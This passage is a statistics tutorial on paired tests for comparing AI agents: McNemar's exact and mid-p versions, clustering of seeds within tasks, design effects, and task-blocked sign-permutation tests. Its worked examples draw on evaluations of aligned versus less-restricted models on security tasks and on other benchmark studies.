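| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000011 | 0.0000057 | 0.000020 | 0.000051 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 0.000031 | 0.000015 | 0.000063 | 0.00018 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.180 | 0.109 | 0.096 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.074 |

Only the Llama verdict depends on the version.

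In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared how often the different versions of the test give false positives. They used 9,595 scenarios in which the null hypothesis was true, with 10 to 100 pairs, success probabilities from 0 to 100% and varying degrees of association between the paired outcomes. For each scenario, they considered every possible set of results and calculated how often each version would give a p-value at or below 0.05.

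| Version | Mean false-alarm rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none |
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.37% | 29% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | none |

The exact test's false-positive rate falls so far below 5% because its p-values come in jumps. With 22 discordant pairs, a split of 17 to 5 gives 0.017 and a split of 16 to 6 gives 0.053, with nothing in between. A cut-off of 0.05 therefore behaves like one of 0.017. Fagerland and colleagues discuss a medical example with this 16-to-6 split, from 161 cancer patients before and after a treatment. The mid-p value is 0.035, so the exact and mid-p tests again lead to different conclusions.

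This strictness lowers power. To detect a gap of 15 percentage points with 80% power, the exact test needed about 113 pairs on average and the mid-p test about 104. Fagerland and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use the exact test "in any situation", and also reject the continuity-corrected version. They recommend the mid-p test, or the asymptotic test for researchers who can accept small but frequent breaches of the 5% limit. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, likewise describes the mid-p test as often preferred for small to moderate samples.

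The averages exaggerate the exact test's strictness in ordinary studies. Fagerland and colleagues gave equal weight to every success probability from 0 to 100%, and they point out that the extremes pull the mean rates down because discordant pairs are scarce there. But the agents here are near one of those extremes, with success rates between 0 and 14%. The study's 150 pairs are above the range of 10 to 100, though the number of discordant pairs matters more than the total.

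The argument for the exact test is that its false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% for any number of discordant pairs, which the mid-p test doesn't guarantee. Suppose two equally good models produce exactly five discordant pairs. All five will favour the same model with probability 2/32, and that result is significant under the mid-p test, so its false-alarm rate is 6.25%. The rates that Fagerland and colleagues calculated stay below 5% because they are averages over every number of discordant pairs a study might have produced, including numbers too small for any result to be significant. A reader who knows there were five may reasonably consider that average irrelevant.

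An exact test can also be less strict than McNemar's. The exact unconditional test considers every table that the full set of pairs could have produced, instead of treating the number of discordant pairs as fixed. It then takes the largest p-value over all possible rates of disagreement. Its false-alarm rate cannot exceed 5%, and averaged 3.7% in the same scenarios. However, the test is much harder to calculate, and in 2013 only one specialist program offered it. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) makes a similar case for unpaired data. With up to about two hours of computing, its exact tests come close to the power of a mid-p test for trials of up to 300 participants.

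For pairs as lopsided as Llama's, some other methods give much smaller p-values than mid-p. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of how the wording of requests affects email agents, warns that a bootstrap test over all items finds a gap too readily when few pairs are discordant. For Llama, a resample of the 150 pairs shows no gap only if it misses all five discordant ones, which has a probability of (145/150)¹⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. Doubling that gives a p-value of 0.012, a fifth of the exact one.

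Either the exact or the mid-p version of McNemar's test is defensible if the researcher chooses it before seeing the results. Someone who computes both and reports the smaller p-value is using the mid-p test, because its p-value is always smaller. David and Gervais named the exact test in their plan, so the Llama gap is not significant by that plan. The exact test seems the better default for comparisons like these, where very few pairs are discordant and a false claim about safety training could mislead people. The mid-p test makes more sense for screening many models, if missing a real gap would be the worse mistake.

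### How few verdicts can change the answer

With few discordant pairs, a p-value can depend on how a researcher scores one or two runs. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, tested language agents on 50 written briefs for topology optimization, a method for calculating where a mechanical part needs material. The agents had to turn each brief into a precise specification, or refuse if the brief was impossible. They worked from the text alone in one condition and had tools for building and checking the specification in another.

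At first, adding tools changed seven briefs from wrong to correct and two from correct to wrong, the same discordant counts as in the reconstructed Qwen table, which gives a p-value of 0.18. One of the two researchers then reviewed 41 contested outputs from all the conditions. These were valid specifications that matched none of the accepted answers, and the reviewer accepted 19 of them as reasonable readings of an ambiguous brief. The text-only total stayed at 37 correct, while the total with tools rose from 42 to 44. The discordant counts became eight and one, and two changed verdicts were enough to make the result significant (p = 0.039).

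The review also made one significant result non-significant. Before the review, one company's agent beat another's on all eight discordant briefs (p = 0.0078). Afterwards, only four discordant briefs remained and the p-value was 0.12.

That reviewer could see which condition had produced each output. The other researcher repeated the review without that information and agreed on 33 of the 41. With the second set of verdicts, the gain from tools was still significant (p = 0.021), but the gain from letting the agent ask questions was not. In the first review, asking questions had corrected six briefs and broken none (p = 0.031). In the second, it corrected five and broke none (p = 0.063). Yang and Wang call their tests descriptive and note that "a single reversed verdict" can raise the p-value of either main test above 0.05.

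The same p-value can also accompany gains of very different sizes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains McNemar's test with an invented example that has the same eight-to-one split, but among 20 instances instead of 50. The p-value is still 0.039, but the accuracy gap is 35 percentage points instead of 14.

The Gemma results are much more robust. With everything else unchanged, the less-restricted 31B model would have to lose 14 of its 21 successes before the exact p-value rose above 0.05, and the 26B model would have to lose 11 of its 16. David and Gervais used an automatic check, so there are no human verdicts to dispute, but an error in the check would have the same effect as a wrong verdict. The p-value also depends on the harness. On the ten-task subset, the less-restricted 31B model leads by 5 successes to none under the strict version,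 which gives a p-value of 0.0625, and by 10 to none under the forgiving version, which gives 0.002.

### When another test fits better

McNemar's test cannot use graded scores. A researcher could turn the grounding score into a success or failure by requiring at least four points, but the test would then ignore a rise from 0 to 3 and count a rise from 3 to 4 as a change from failure to success. The result might also change with the cut-off. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, uses McNemar's exact test for whether a model gives the correct dictionary form of a word. It uses a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error, for sentence-level translation scores. David and Gervais use a sign-permutation test on task averages for grounding.

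McNemar's test also requires both halves of a pair to measure the same variable, such as success. A researcher could make a two-by-two table of whether a model refused and whether it succeeded, but the test would only check whether refusals were as common as successes, not whether the two were related.

McNemar's test compares only two models or conditions at a time. Comparing every pair among the less-restricted Gemma 31B and the aligned model's three prompt conditions would take six tests and a correction for multiple comparisons. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's to more than two conditions. Its null hypothesis is that all the conditions have the same success rate, so a significant result does not identify which ones differ.

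Fisher's exact test is the usual choice when the runs have no natural partners. It compares the two success totals and treats the two sets of runs as independent. *NeutronGym* uses it for two sets of runs that covered the same tasks but were separate episodes. This avoids arbitrary pairing but loses any precision gained from comparing the models on the same tasks. Pairing added no precision for Gemma 31B, where Fisher's test on 21 of 150 against 1 of 150 gives a p-value of about 0.0000055, roughly half the 0.0000110 from McNemar's test.

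## Are five seeds of one task five separate pieces of evidence?

We learn more about how a model handles a task from five seeds than from one, but much less about other tasks than we would from five new tasks. A model that misreads the code with seed 0 may well misread it again with seed 1. Runs on the same task tend to have similar outcomes, which statisticians call clustering. How much clustering weakens a result depends on how similar the runs are and on whether the claim concerns only the tasks in the study or also others like them.

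### How similar repeated runs are

*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. Only the seed changed between runs. Astra earned full credit in 218 of the 250 runs, or 87.2%. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the average number of tasks expected in each row if every run had an independent 87.2% chance of success.

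| Successful runs out of five | Tasks observed | Tasks expected from independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.002 |

All five of Astra's runs failed on six of the tasks, though independent runs would almost never fail the same task five times. Once we know how the first run on a task ended, the other four add very little information.

Other agents are less predictable. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight, so only the other 35 could change its total between runs. Repeating the evaluation with the same agent changed its success rate by 1.17 percentage points.

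Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times. The success rate from a single pass through the 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points within a combination. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with one of the harnesses. It solved an estimated 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so five seeds would give mixed results on about 37% of the tasks.

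A tiny difference early in a run can decide its outcome. In one example at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens in two runs, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. It then searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run fixed the bug. Such differences matter on tasks of moderate difficulty. On very easy or very hard tasks, the outcome is the same whatever the wording, so results on a benchmark with many such tasks will cluster strongly by task.

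### Measuring the similarity

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ρ = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance).

The between-task variance measures how widely the tasks' true success rates are spread. The within-task variance measures how much single runs vary around their own task's rate. If ρ is 1, all runs of a task end the same way, and if it is 0, knowing the task does not help predict the outcome. For the Astra runs, ρ is about 0.93, estimated here from the counts in the table.

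Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ with 64 runs per question on two benchmarks. GAIA tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES requires an agent to combine facts from several documents. On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.304 (GPT-4o on the hardest level) to 0.774 (GPT-5 on the easiest). On 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight model configurations.

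ρ is the share of variance that lies between tasks, so it does not show how much an agent's runs vary in absolute terms. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a low ρ as a warning that an agent is inconsistent, which can therefore mislead. The published figures imply a within-task variance of about 0.043 for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level and 0.054 for GPT-5 on the easiest, so GPT-4o varied slightly less from run to run even though its ρ was much lower. GPT-4o succeeded in only 6.6% of those runs, and when a model fails nearly every run, its success rate can't differ much between tasks. The same could apply to David and Gervais's eight models, whose success rates range from 0 to 14%.

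Five seeds per task are also rather few for estimating ρ. The estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest level fell steadily from 0.428 with two runs per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the between-task variance from the spread of the task averages, but chance variation between runs also adds to that spread. With T seeds per task, a researcher can correct for this by subtracting the within-task variance divided by T from the variance of the task averages.

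### What clustered runs are worth

Suppose a single run's score has variance v, and any two runs of the same task have correlation ρ. The sum of m runs then has a variance made up of m terms of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent runs, the variance would be v/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the mean equally well. The table shows the results for 150 runs with five seeds per task.

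| ρ | Where it comes from | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no clustering | 1.00 | 150 |
| 0.304 | GAIA, lowest value | 2.22 | 68 |
| 0.774 | GAIA, highest value | 4.10 | 37 |
| 0.93 | Astra on OSWorld | 4.72 | 32 |
| 1 | identical outcomes within each task | 5.00 | 30 |

The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. An analysis that treated the 150 runs as independent would need to multiply its standard error by about 1.5 at one GAIA value and about 2.0 at the other.

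With many runs per task, the error becomes severe. GPT-5 answered the 26 hardest GAIA questions 64 times each, for 1,664 runs, and scored 44.2%. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.4 points either side. The interval Mustahsan and colleagues report is about 16 points either side, from 28.1% to 60.4%, because 26 questions are a small sample of questions of that kind.

These values of ρ describe scores, but a paired test uses the gaps between the two models' scores, which can cluster more or less than the scores do. If the same tasks are hard for both models, pairing cancels much of the difference between tasks, and ρ falls. Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds the question noise left after pairing, which implies that ρ is below 0.5 for most of the gaps in that study.

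Pairing can't do this for Gemma 26B because the aligned model never succeeded. The success gap in each pair is the less-restricted model's score, so the gaps cluster exactly as its 16 successes do. Based on the totals alone, those successes could come from 16 tasks, each solved once, or from just four tasks, three of them solved with every seed.

### These tasks, or tasks like these?

Whether clustering is a problem depends on whether the claim is about these 50 tasks or about tasks of this kind. The standard errors given here for Astra's 87.2% are calculated from the published counts. If Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the evaluation on the same 50 tasks, the new average of five runs would have a standard error of 0.6 points, because each task's outcome rarely changes between runs. If they drew 50 new tasks of the same kind, it would be about 4.6 points. A formula that treats all 250 runs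 as independent gives 2.1 points, which is wrong for both claims.

The 4.6 points are only a rough guide because the formula assumes the tasks were drawn at random. Aggarwal and colleagues instead chose the 50 tasks from a pool of 295 so that earlier agents' results on the subset would resemble their results on the full set.

The same distinction applies to a gap between two models. Suppose a researcher wants to claim only that the less-restricted Gemma 31B outperforms the aligned version on David and Gervais's 30 tasks. The tasks are then fixed, and each new seed adds evidence because it gives each model another chance to succeed or fail. McNemar's test on individual runs is exact for the null hypothesis that the two models have the same chance of success on every task. Under that hypothesis, the discordant pairs behave like independent coin tosses, as long as the runs do not affect one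 another. Leftover files from an earlier run, or a server fault that spoils several runs in a row, would break that condition.

But rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the models differ on at least one task. If one model solved two tasks with all five seeds, the other never solved them, and both always failed the remaining 28, all 10 discordant pairs would favor the first model and the p-value would be 0.002. This would be strong evidence that the models differ on those two tasks, but very little evidence about how they would compare on a new one.

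If the claim is about security tasks of this kind, the 30 tasks are a sample, and the null hypothesis becomes that the average gap over all such tasks is zero. Individual tasks may still favour one model or the other. In an extreme case, one model succeeds with every seed on half of all tasks and fails with every seed on the rest, while the other model does the reverse, so neither is better overall. A random sample of 30 tasks then yields 150 discordant pairs in blocks of five. If 18 tasks happen to favour one model and 12 the other, the runs split 90 to 60 and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02. A split at least that uneven occurs in 36% of samples, so the test's false alarm rate is 36% instead of the intended maximum of 5%.

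For the less-restricted Gemma 26B, the run-level p-value is 0.000031 regardless of how its 16 successes are spread across tasks. If each task counts as one coin toss, the p-value is the same when the successes come from 16 different tasks, but rises to 0.125 when they come from four. David and Gervais's plan therefore includes a test that treats tasks as units, alongside McNemar's test.

Sometimes the right unit is a group of related tasks rather than a single task. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two sets of probes and worded each question six ways. Answers to the six versions are correlated, so Kaplan resamples whole questions and counts 30 units per set instead of 180. Similarly, if two of the security tasks had the same defect planted in nearly identical code, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

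No calculation can turn a hand-built set of tasks into a random sample. Treating David and Gervais's tasks as a sample gives a reasonable idea of how much the result might change with another set built the same way. It gives no information about large codebases or live systems, because the tasks are all small and local.

### Tests and intervals that leave something out

Run-level tests are common in studies of agent safety. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether the wording of a system prompt changes how often agents attempt forbidden tool calls. It used 42 jailbreak scenarios, each in two versions, with three runs per configuration. To compare two prompts, it pooled scenarios, versions and runs "to maximize power" and applied a two-proportion z-test, which treats every run as independent. Sixteen of the 18 comparisons were significant after correction.

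That test makes two mistakes. It ignores the clustering, which makes the standard error too small for a claim about jailbreaks in general. It also ignores that both prompts faced the same scenarios, so the standard error is too large because differences between scenarios partly cancel. The larger effects should remain significant despite these mistakes. The wording shifted the rate of safe behaviour by 57 percentage points in the most sensitive model and 21 in the least. Even if each scenario counted only once and pairing did not reduce the standard error, 57 points would be more than five standard errors, but 21 would be slightly less than two.

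Confidence intervals can have the same weakness. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. After Messing added the variation due to the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing also notes that OpenAI resamples only the attempts at each problem, and that it warns in its system cards that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

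Messing advises readers to treat rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. This is sound advice for anyone choosing a model for other work, but the rerun interval is appropriate for a claim about those 89 tasks in that harness.

Messing's best-known figures come from applications to safety and political ideology, where the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, mainly because they left out variation from the choice of prompt and of the language model that grades the answers. Those percentages don't measure the effect of ignoring repeated seeds, but the underlying problem is similar, because more data cannot average out the effect of a grader or prompt that never changes. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with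 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average for that particular grader and prompt.

David and Gervais's main runs all use one harness, so adding seeds or tasks would not show how much the gap varies between harnesses.

### More tasks or more seeds?

A researcher who can afford a certain number of runs must decide how to divide them. Let τ² be the variance of the true gaps between tasks, and σ² the variance of a single pair's gap around the true gap for its task. Averaging T seeds leaves each task gap with a variance of τ² + σ²/T, because the seeds reduce only the luck. Averaging n independent tasks then divides everything by n:

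variance of the mean gap = τ²/n + σ²/(nT).

The total number of pairs is nT. If the budget fixes that number, the second term stays the same however the researcher divides the pairs between tasks and seeds, but the first term shrinks as n grows. The best design for a claim about tasks in general therefore uses as many tasks as possible, with one seed each.

In the reconstructed Gemma 31B counts, the success gap has a total variance of 0.129 per pair. The table is based on an illustrative assumption that half of this variance comes from differences between tasks, so τ² and σ² are both 0.0645 and ρ is 0.5. Standard errors are in percentage points.

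| Tasks | Seeds per task | Pairs | Standard error, tasks of this kind | Standard error, these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 150 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 75 | 2 | 150 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Doubling the seeds on 30 tasks adds 150 pairs and lowers the general standard error from 5.1 points to 4.9. Using those 150 pairs on 30 new tasks instead lowers it to 3.6. With only the original 30 tasks, even unlimited seeds could not lower it below 4.6. The last column omits τ² because fixed tasks contribute no sampling error, so the standard error there depends on the total number of pairs, and extra seeds reduce it accordingly.

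Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a fixed total of 400 runs. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. On MMLU, Messing found that asking every question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls first on new questions and then, once those ran out, on different wordings of the prompt.

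Running more seeds is the right choice when no more tasks are available or when the claim concerns a fixed benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures cover only the noise from reruns and assume 500 tasks. With 30 tasks of similar variability, the standard deviation of a single pass's score would be about four times as large, roughly 6 points instead of the median of 1.5 they report.

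A design with one seed per task cannot separate τ² from σ². Estimating ρ requires at least two seeds per task, and a small pilot with several seeds can show whether repeats are worth running.

New tasks also cost more than new runs, because someone has to write the code, plant the defect and build the automatic check. Suppose a new task costs k times as much as running one pair. For a given total cost, the variance is smallest with T = √(kσ²/τ²) seeds per task. If the two variances are equal, five seeds are the best choice when a task costs as much as 25 pairs. If the gaps were as consistent within tasks as Astra's scores, the best choice at the same costs would be only one or two seeds.

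## How does a task-blocked sign-permutation test judge gaps in success and grounding?

The task-blocked sign-permutation test averages the gap between the two models over each task's seeds, so five seeds of one task count as one piece of evidence. It then checks whether these average gaps favour one model more strongly than they would if their signs were random. In David and Gervais's study, the test's p-values for success are much larger than those from McNemar's test.

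### Flipping the sign of whole tasks

The test has four steps:

1. For each task and seed, subtract the aligned model's score from the less-restricted model's. Average the differences over the seeds to get the task gap.
2. Average the gaps over all n tasks to get the observed mean gap.
3. Keep the size of every task gap, but set the signs to plus or minus in every possible combination and work out the mean gap each time. With n tasks there are 2ⁿ sign patterns.
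4. Count the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. The p-value is this count divided by 2ⁿ.

Suppose four tasks have grounding gaps of +1.2, +0.8, +0.4 and −0.2 (invented numbers). They sum to 2.2, so the mean gap is 0.55. Comparing sums is equivalent to comparing means because every sign pattern contains the same four tasks. Of the 16 sign patterns, only the observed one and the all-positive one, which sums to 2.6, reach 2.2 or more. Their mirror images sum to −2.2 and −2.6, so four of the 16 patterns are at least as extreme as the data, and p is 0.25.

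Flipping the sign of a task's gap is equivalent to swapping the two models' names on all of that task's runs. If the names made no difference, the swapped results would have been as likely as the real ones, so the mean gaps from different combinations of flips show how large a gap can arise by chance. All five seeds of a task flip together, so if they all favoured one model before the flip, they all favour the other after it. This preserves the clustering of results within tasks. The p-value also doesn't depend on how the researcher matched the seeds, because each task's gap is the same however they are matched.

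### Why grounding scores suit the test

The first step works with any numerical score. Over five seeds, a task's average grounding gap can take any value from −5 to +5 in steps of 0.2, and the test uses the full size of that gap. McNemar's test would lose this information because it reduces each score to a success or failure.

More tasks can also affect the p-value for grounding than for success. Only informative tasks, those with a nonzero gap, can affect a p-value, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. If both models fail a task with every seed, its success gap is zero. But one model may still have named the right function more often than the other, which makes the task informative for grounding.

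For Gemma 31B, for example, the grounding gap of 0.64 points is 12.8% of the five-point scale, close to the success gap of 13.3 percentage points. But the task-blocked p-value is 0.0022 for grounding and 0.0236 for success, probably in large part because more tasks contribute to the grounding test.

### Sixteen successes on six tasks

The published totals do not show how the less-restricted Gemma 26B's 16 successes were spread over the 30 security tasks. Suppose it solved six tasks, with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 successful seeds, an invented split that is compatible with the published results. The aligned model never succeeded, so all six gaps favour the less-restricted model and add up to 16 successes. Giving any gap a minus sign lowers the total. Only two of the 64 possible sign patterns, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as the data. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, and David and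 Gervais report 0.0315.

Any other split of the 16 successes over six tasks would give the same p-value, for the same reason. Five tasks would give 0.0625, and seven would give 0.0156. The published value therefore implies exactly six tasks, although this count is a reconstruction. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0000305, which is 1,024 times smaller than 2/64, because it treats the 16 discordant pairs as separate coin tosses. That is ten more tosses than the six tasks provide, and each extra toss halves the p-value.

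The task-level result is also much easier to overturn. In the invented split, two tasks have only one success each. If the automatic check had wrongly accepted either success, five informative tasks would remain and p would rise to 0.0625. McNemar's result would still be significant without ten of the successes.

The Gemma 31B p-value of 0.0236 also reveals something about individual tasks. The aligned model succeeded once. If the less-restricted model had also solved that task with at least one seed, no task would favour the aligned model, and the exact p-value would again be 2 divided by a power of two. The nearest such values are 0.0156 and 0.031, and neither fits. An exact value of 0.0234 does fit, and it arises in two ways:

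- the less-restricted model solved seven tasks, one of them with only one seed, and the aligned model solved a different task (6 of 256 patterns);
- the less-restricted model solved eight tasks, four of them with only one seed, and the aligned model solved a different task (12 of 512 patterns).

Either way, the aligned model's only success was apparently on a task that the less-restricted model never solved.

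David and Gervais report task-blocked p-values for three comparisons. The third compares the Gemma 31B pair on eight short non-security code-repair tasks, with five seeds each. In the table, the exact p-values for success and the numbers of informative tasks are reconstructions.

| Suite | Tasks | Success gap (points) | Published success p | Exact success p | Tasks informative for success | Grounding gap | Published grounding p |
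|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B, security | 30 | +13.3 | 0.0236 | 0.0234 | 8 or 9 | +0.64 | 0.0022 |
| Gemma 26B, security | 30 | +10.7 | 0.0315 | 0.03125 | 6 | +2.48 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma 31B, standard coding | 8 | +37.5 | 0.2500 | 0.25 | 3 | +1.55 | 0.0156 |

Both security success gaps remain narrowly significant when tasks are the unit of analysis, but correcting for tests of all four model pairs would raise both p-values above 0.05. The evidence for the grounding gaps is stronger.

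### Fewer than six informative tasks

With k informative tasks, 2ᵏ sign patterns matter. The all-plus and all-minus patterns give the largest possible gaps, so they always count as at least as extreme as the data. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 2/2ᵏ.

| Informative tasks | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

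With five informative tasks or fewer, the result cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, even if one model wins them all. With six, all must favour the same model. McNemar's test has the same limit for discordant pairs, but a few tasks can easily produce many of them. Extra seeds lower the smallest possible p-value only if they reveal a difference on a previously tied task.

This limit rules out a significant success gap for either of the non-Gemma pairs. The aligned Llama's five successes came from at most five tasks, and its less-restricted derivative had none, so p is at least 0.0625. For Qwen, p is also at least 0.0625, however the eight aligned and three less-restricted successes are spread over the tasks. These bounds are reconstructed from the published totals, since there are no published task-blocked p-values for either pair.

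The limit also applies when seeds are the units. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), a study of human-like behaviour in language-model agents, planned 228 comparisons between agents with and without different kinds of memory, matching results by seed. It reports that an exact two-sided test on five matched seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. After Holm's correction for 228 tests, no result could be significant unless at least one comparison had 14 or more seeds.

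Sometimes the right unit for sign flipping is larger than a task. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software environments, groups its tasks into 14 families that share a workspace structure and flips the sign of each family as a whole. This preserves any similarity between tasks in the same family. The same approach would fail on the security benchmark if someone wanted to generalise to new classes of security work, because the benchmark has only five task classes. Neither Gemma pair had any successes in two of them, so the lowest possible p-value for success would be 0.25.

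### Three p-values for one coding result

On the standard coding suite, the less-restricted Gemma 31B succeeded in 15 of 40 runs and the aligned version in none. The published p-value of 0.25 requires three tasks on which the two models' results differed. Each task was run with five seeds, so the less-restricted model must have solved those three tasks with every seed and failed the other five with every seed. With these reconstructed results, we can compare three tests on the same outcomes. The first two p-values below are calculated from the reconstruction.

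| Test | What the test rearranges | p | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's exact test | the two models' names within each pair | 0.000061 | in each pair, both models have the same chance of success |
| Label shuffling within tasks | the two models' names among all ten runs of a task | 0.00000012 | on each of these tasks, all ten runs have the same chance of success |
| Task-blocked test | the two models' names on whole tasks | 0.25 | on tasks of this kind, neither model has an advantage |

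McNemar's test has 15 discordant pairs, all favouring the same model, so p is 2/2¹⁵. Label shuffling is instead based on every way to divide a task's ten runs into two groups of five. There are 252 ways for each task and 252³ (about 16 million) for the three informative tasks together. Only two of these separate all the successes from all the failures in the same direction on every task. Label shuffling uses more of the data than McNemar's test because it compares each run with all five of the other model's runs. But it assumes that the runs of a task are interchangeable, so it would be wrong if a shared seed made two runs alike.

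The first two p-values are strong evidence of a difference on these particular tasks. The third concerns the tasks as a sample, and three informative tasks are too few to establish a general advantage, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time. The grounding scores from the same 40 pairs are more useful here, because their p-value of 0.0156 is possible only with at least seven informative tasks, nearly all favouring the less-restricted model.

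Software can print both kinds of p-value without making this distinction clear. *paired-eval*, a Python package for comparing models and agents, includes a demonstration with two prompt formats and four tasks, each repeated four times. Both formats always succeed on two tasks, while only one format succeeds on the other two. The eight discordant pairs give a McNemar p-value of 0.0078. The task-level test gives 0.506, because its p-value can't go below 0.5 with only two informative tasks. The package labels the result "significant" based on the smaller value. That is correct for these four tasks, but a user who wants to know how the formats would perform on new tasks should use the task-level p-value.

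### Why the p-value cannot be zero

With 30 tasks, there are 1,073,741,824 sign patterns. Many programs test a random sample of them instead of the full set. The published p-values appear to come from such a sample, since the success value for Gemma 26B is given as 0.0315, while the exact value is 0.03125. The four-decimal p-values for the 30-task suites are compatible with 10,000 random draws but not with 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000.

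Random sampling of sign patterns may explain the grounding p-value of 0.0000 for Gemma 26B. An exact p-value can't be zero, because the count always includes the observed pattern. With 30 informative tasks, the smallest possible value is about two in a billion. If all 30 tasks favoured the less-restricted model, a program would need more than 500 million random draws, on average, to find one pattern as extreme as the data. After 10,000 draws it would most likely have found none, and dividing that count by 10,000 would give a p-value of zero. A very small positive value would also appear as 0.0000 after rounding.

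Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain how to correct this. If b of m random draws are at least as extreme as the data, the p-value should be

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the observed result is equally likely to hold any rank among the m + 1 results (itself and the m draws). If there are no ties, b is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, so the probability of a value no larger than the observed b is (b + 1)/(m + 1). If none of 10,000 draws is as extreme as the observed result, the corrected p-value is 1/10,001, which would appear in the published results as 0.0001.

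The correction makes almost no difference to a p-value such as 0.0315, but it matters when a researcher runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes, with 1,000 draws for each. Even if no gene has a real effect, about 30 will have an uncorrected p-value of zero. No adjustment for multiple testing can remove these false alarms, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

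Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, argue that this derivation is incomplete because the draws rearrange the observed data and are not new samples from the null distribution. They prove that the test still keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level if the draws include the original data and the permitted rearrangements form a group. In a group, applying two permitted rearrangements in succession gives another permitted one, and each can be reversed. The full set of sign flips forms a group. A researcher who allowed only patterns with exactly 15 of 30 signs flipped, to keep the comparison balanced, would not have a group and might get too many false alarms.

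*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the correction to its random draws, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses every sign pattern when there are 20 tasks or fewer. For 36 tasks, it uses 100,000 random patterns and counts the observed pattern among them.

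Random draws are often unnecessary because there are few enough sign patterns to count them all. For the Gemma 26B success gap, only the 64 patterns of the six informative tasks matter. *FDE-Bench* originally specified 20,000 random draws for a test that has only 16,384 patterns. In a later count of all the patterns, 24 were as extreme as the observed gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0015.

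Even with 30 grounding gaps, a program can count the sign patterns exactly. Each gap multiplied by five is a whole number between −25 and +25, so the total of these numbers lies between −750 and +750. The program can add the tasks one at a time and record how many sign patterns lead to each total, without listing a billion patterns. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, uses this kind of counting for comparisons across 32 training seeds.

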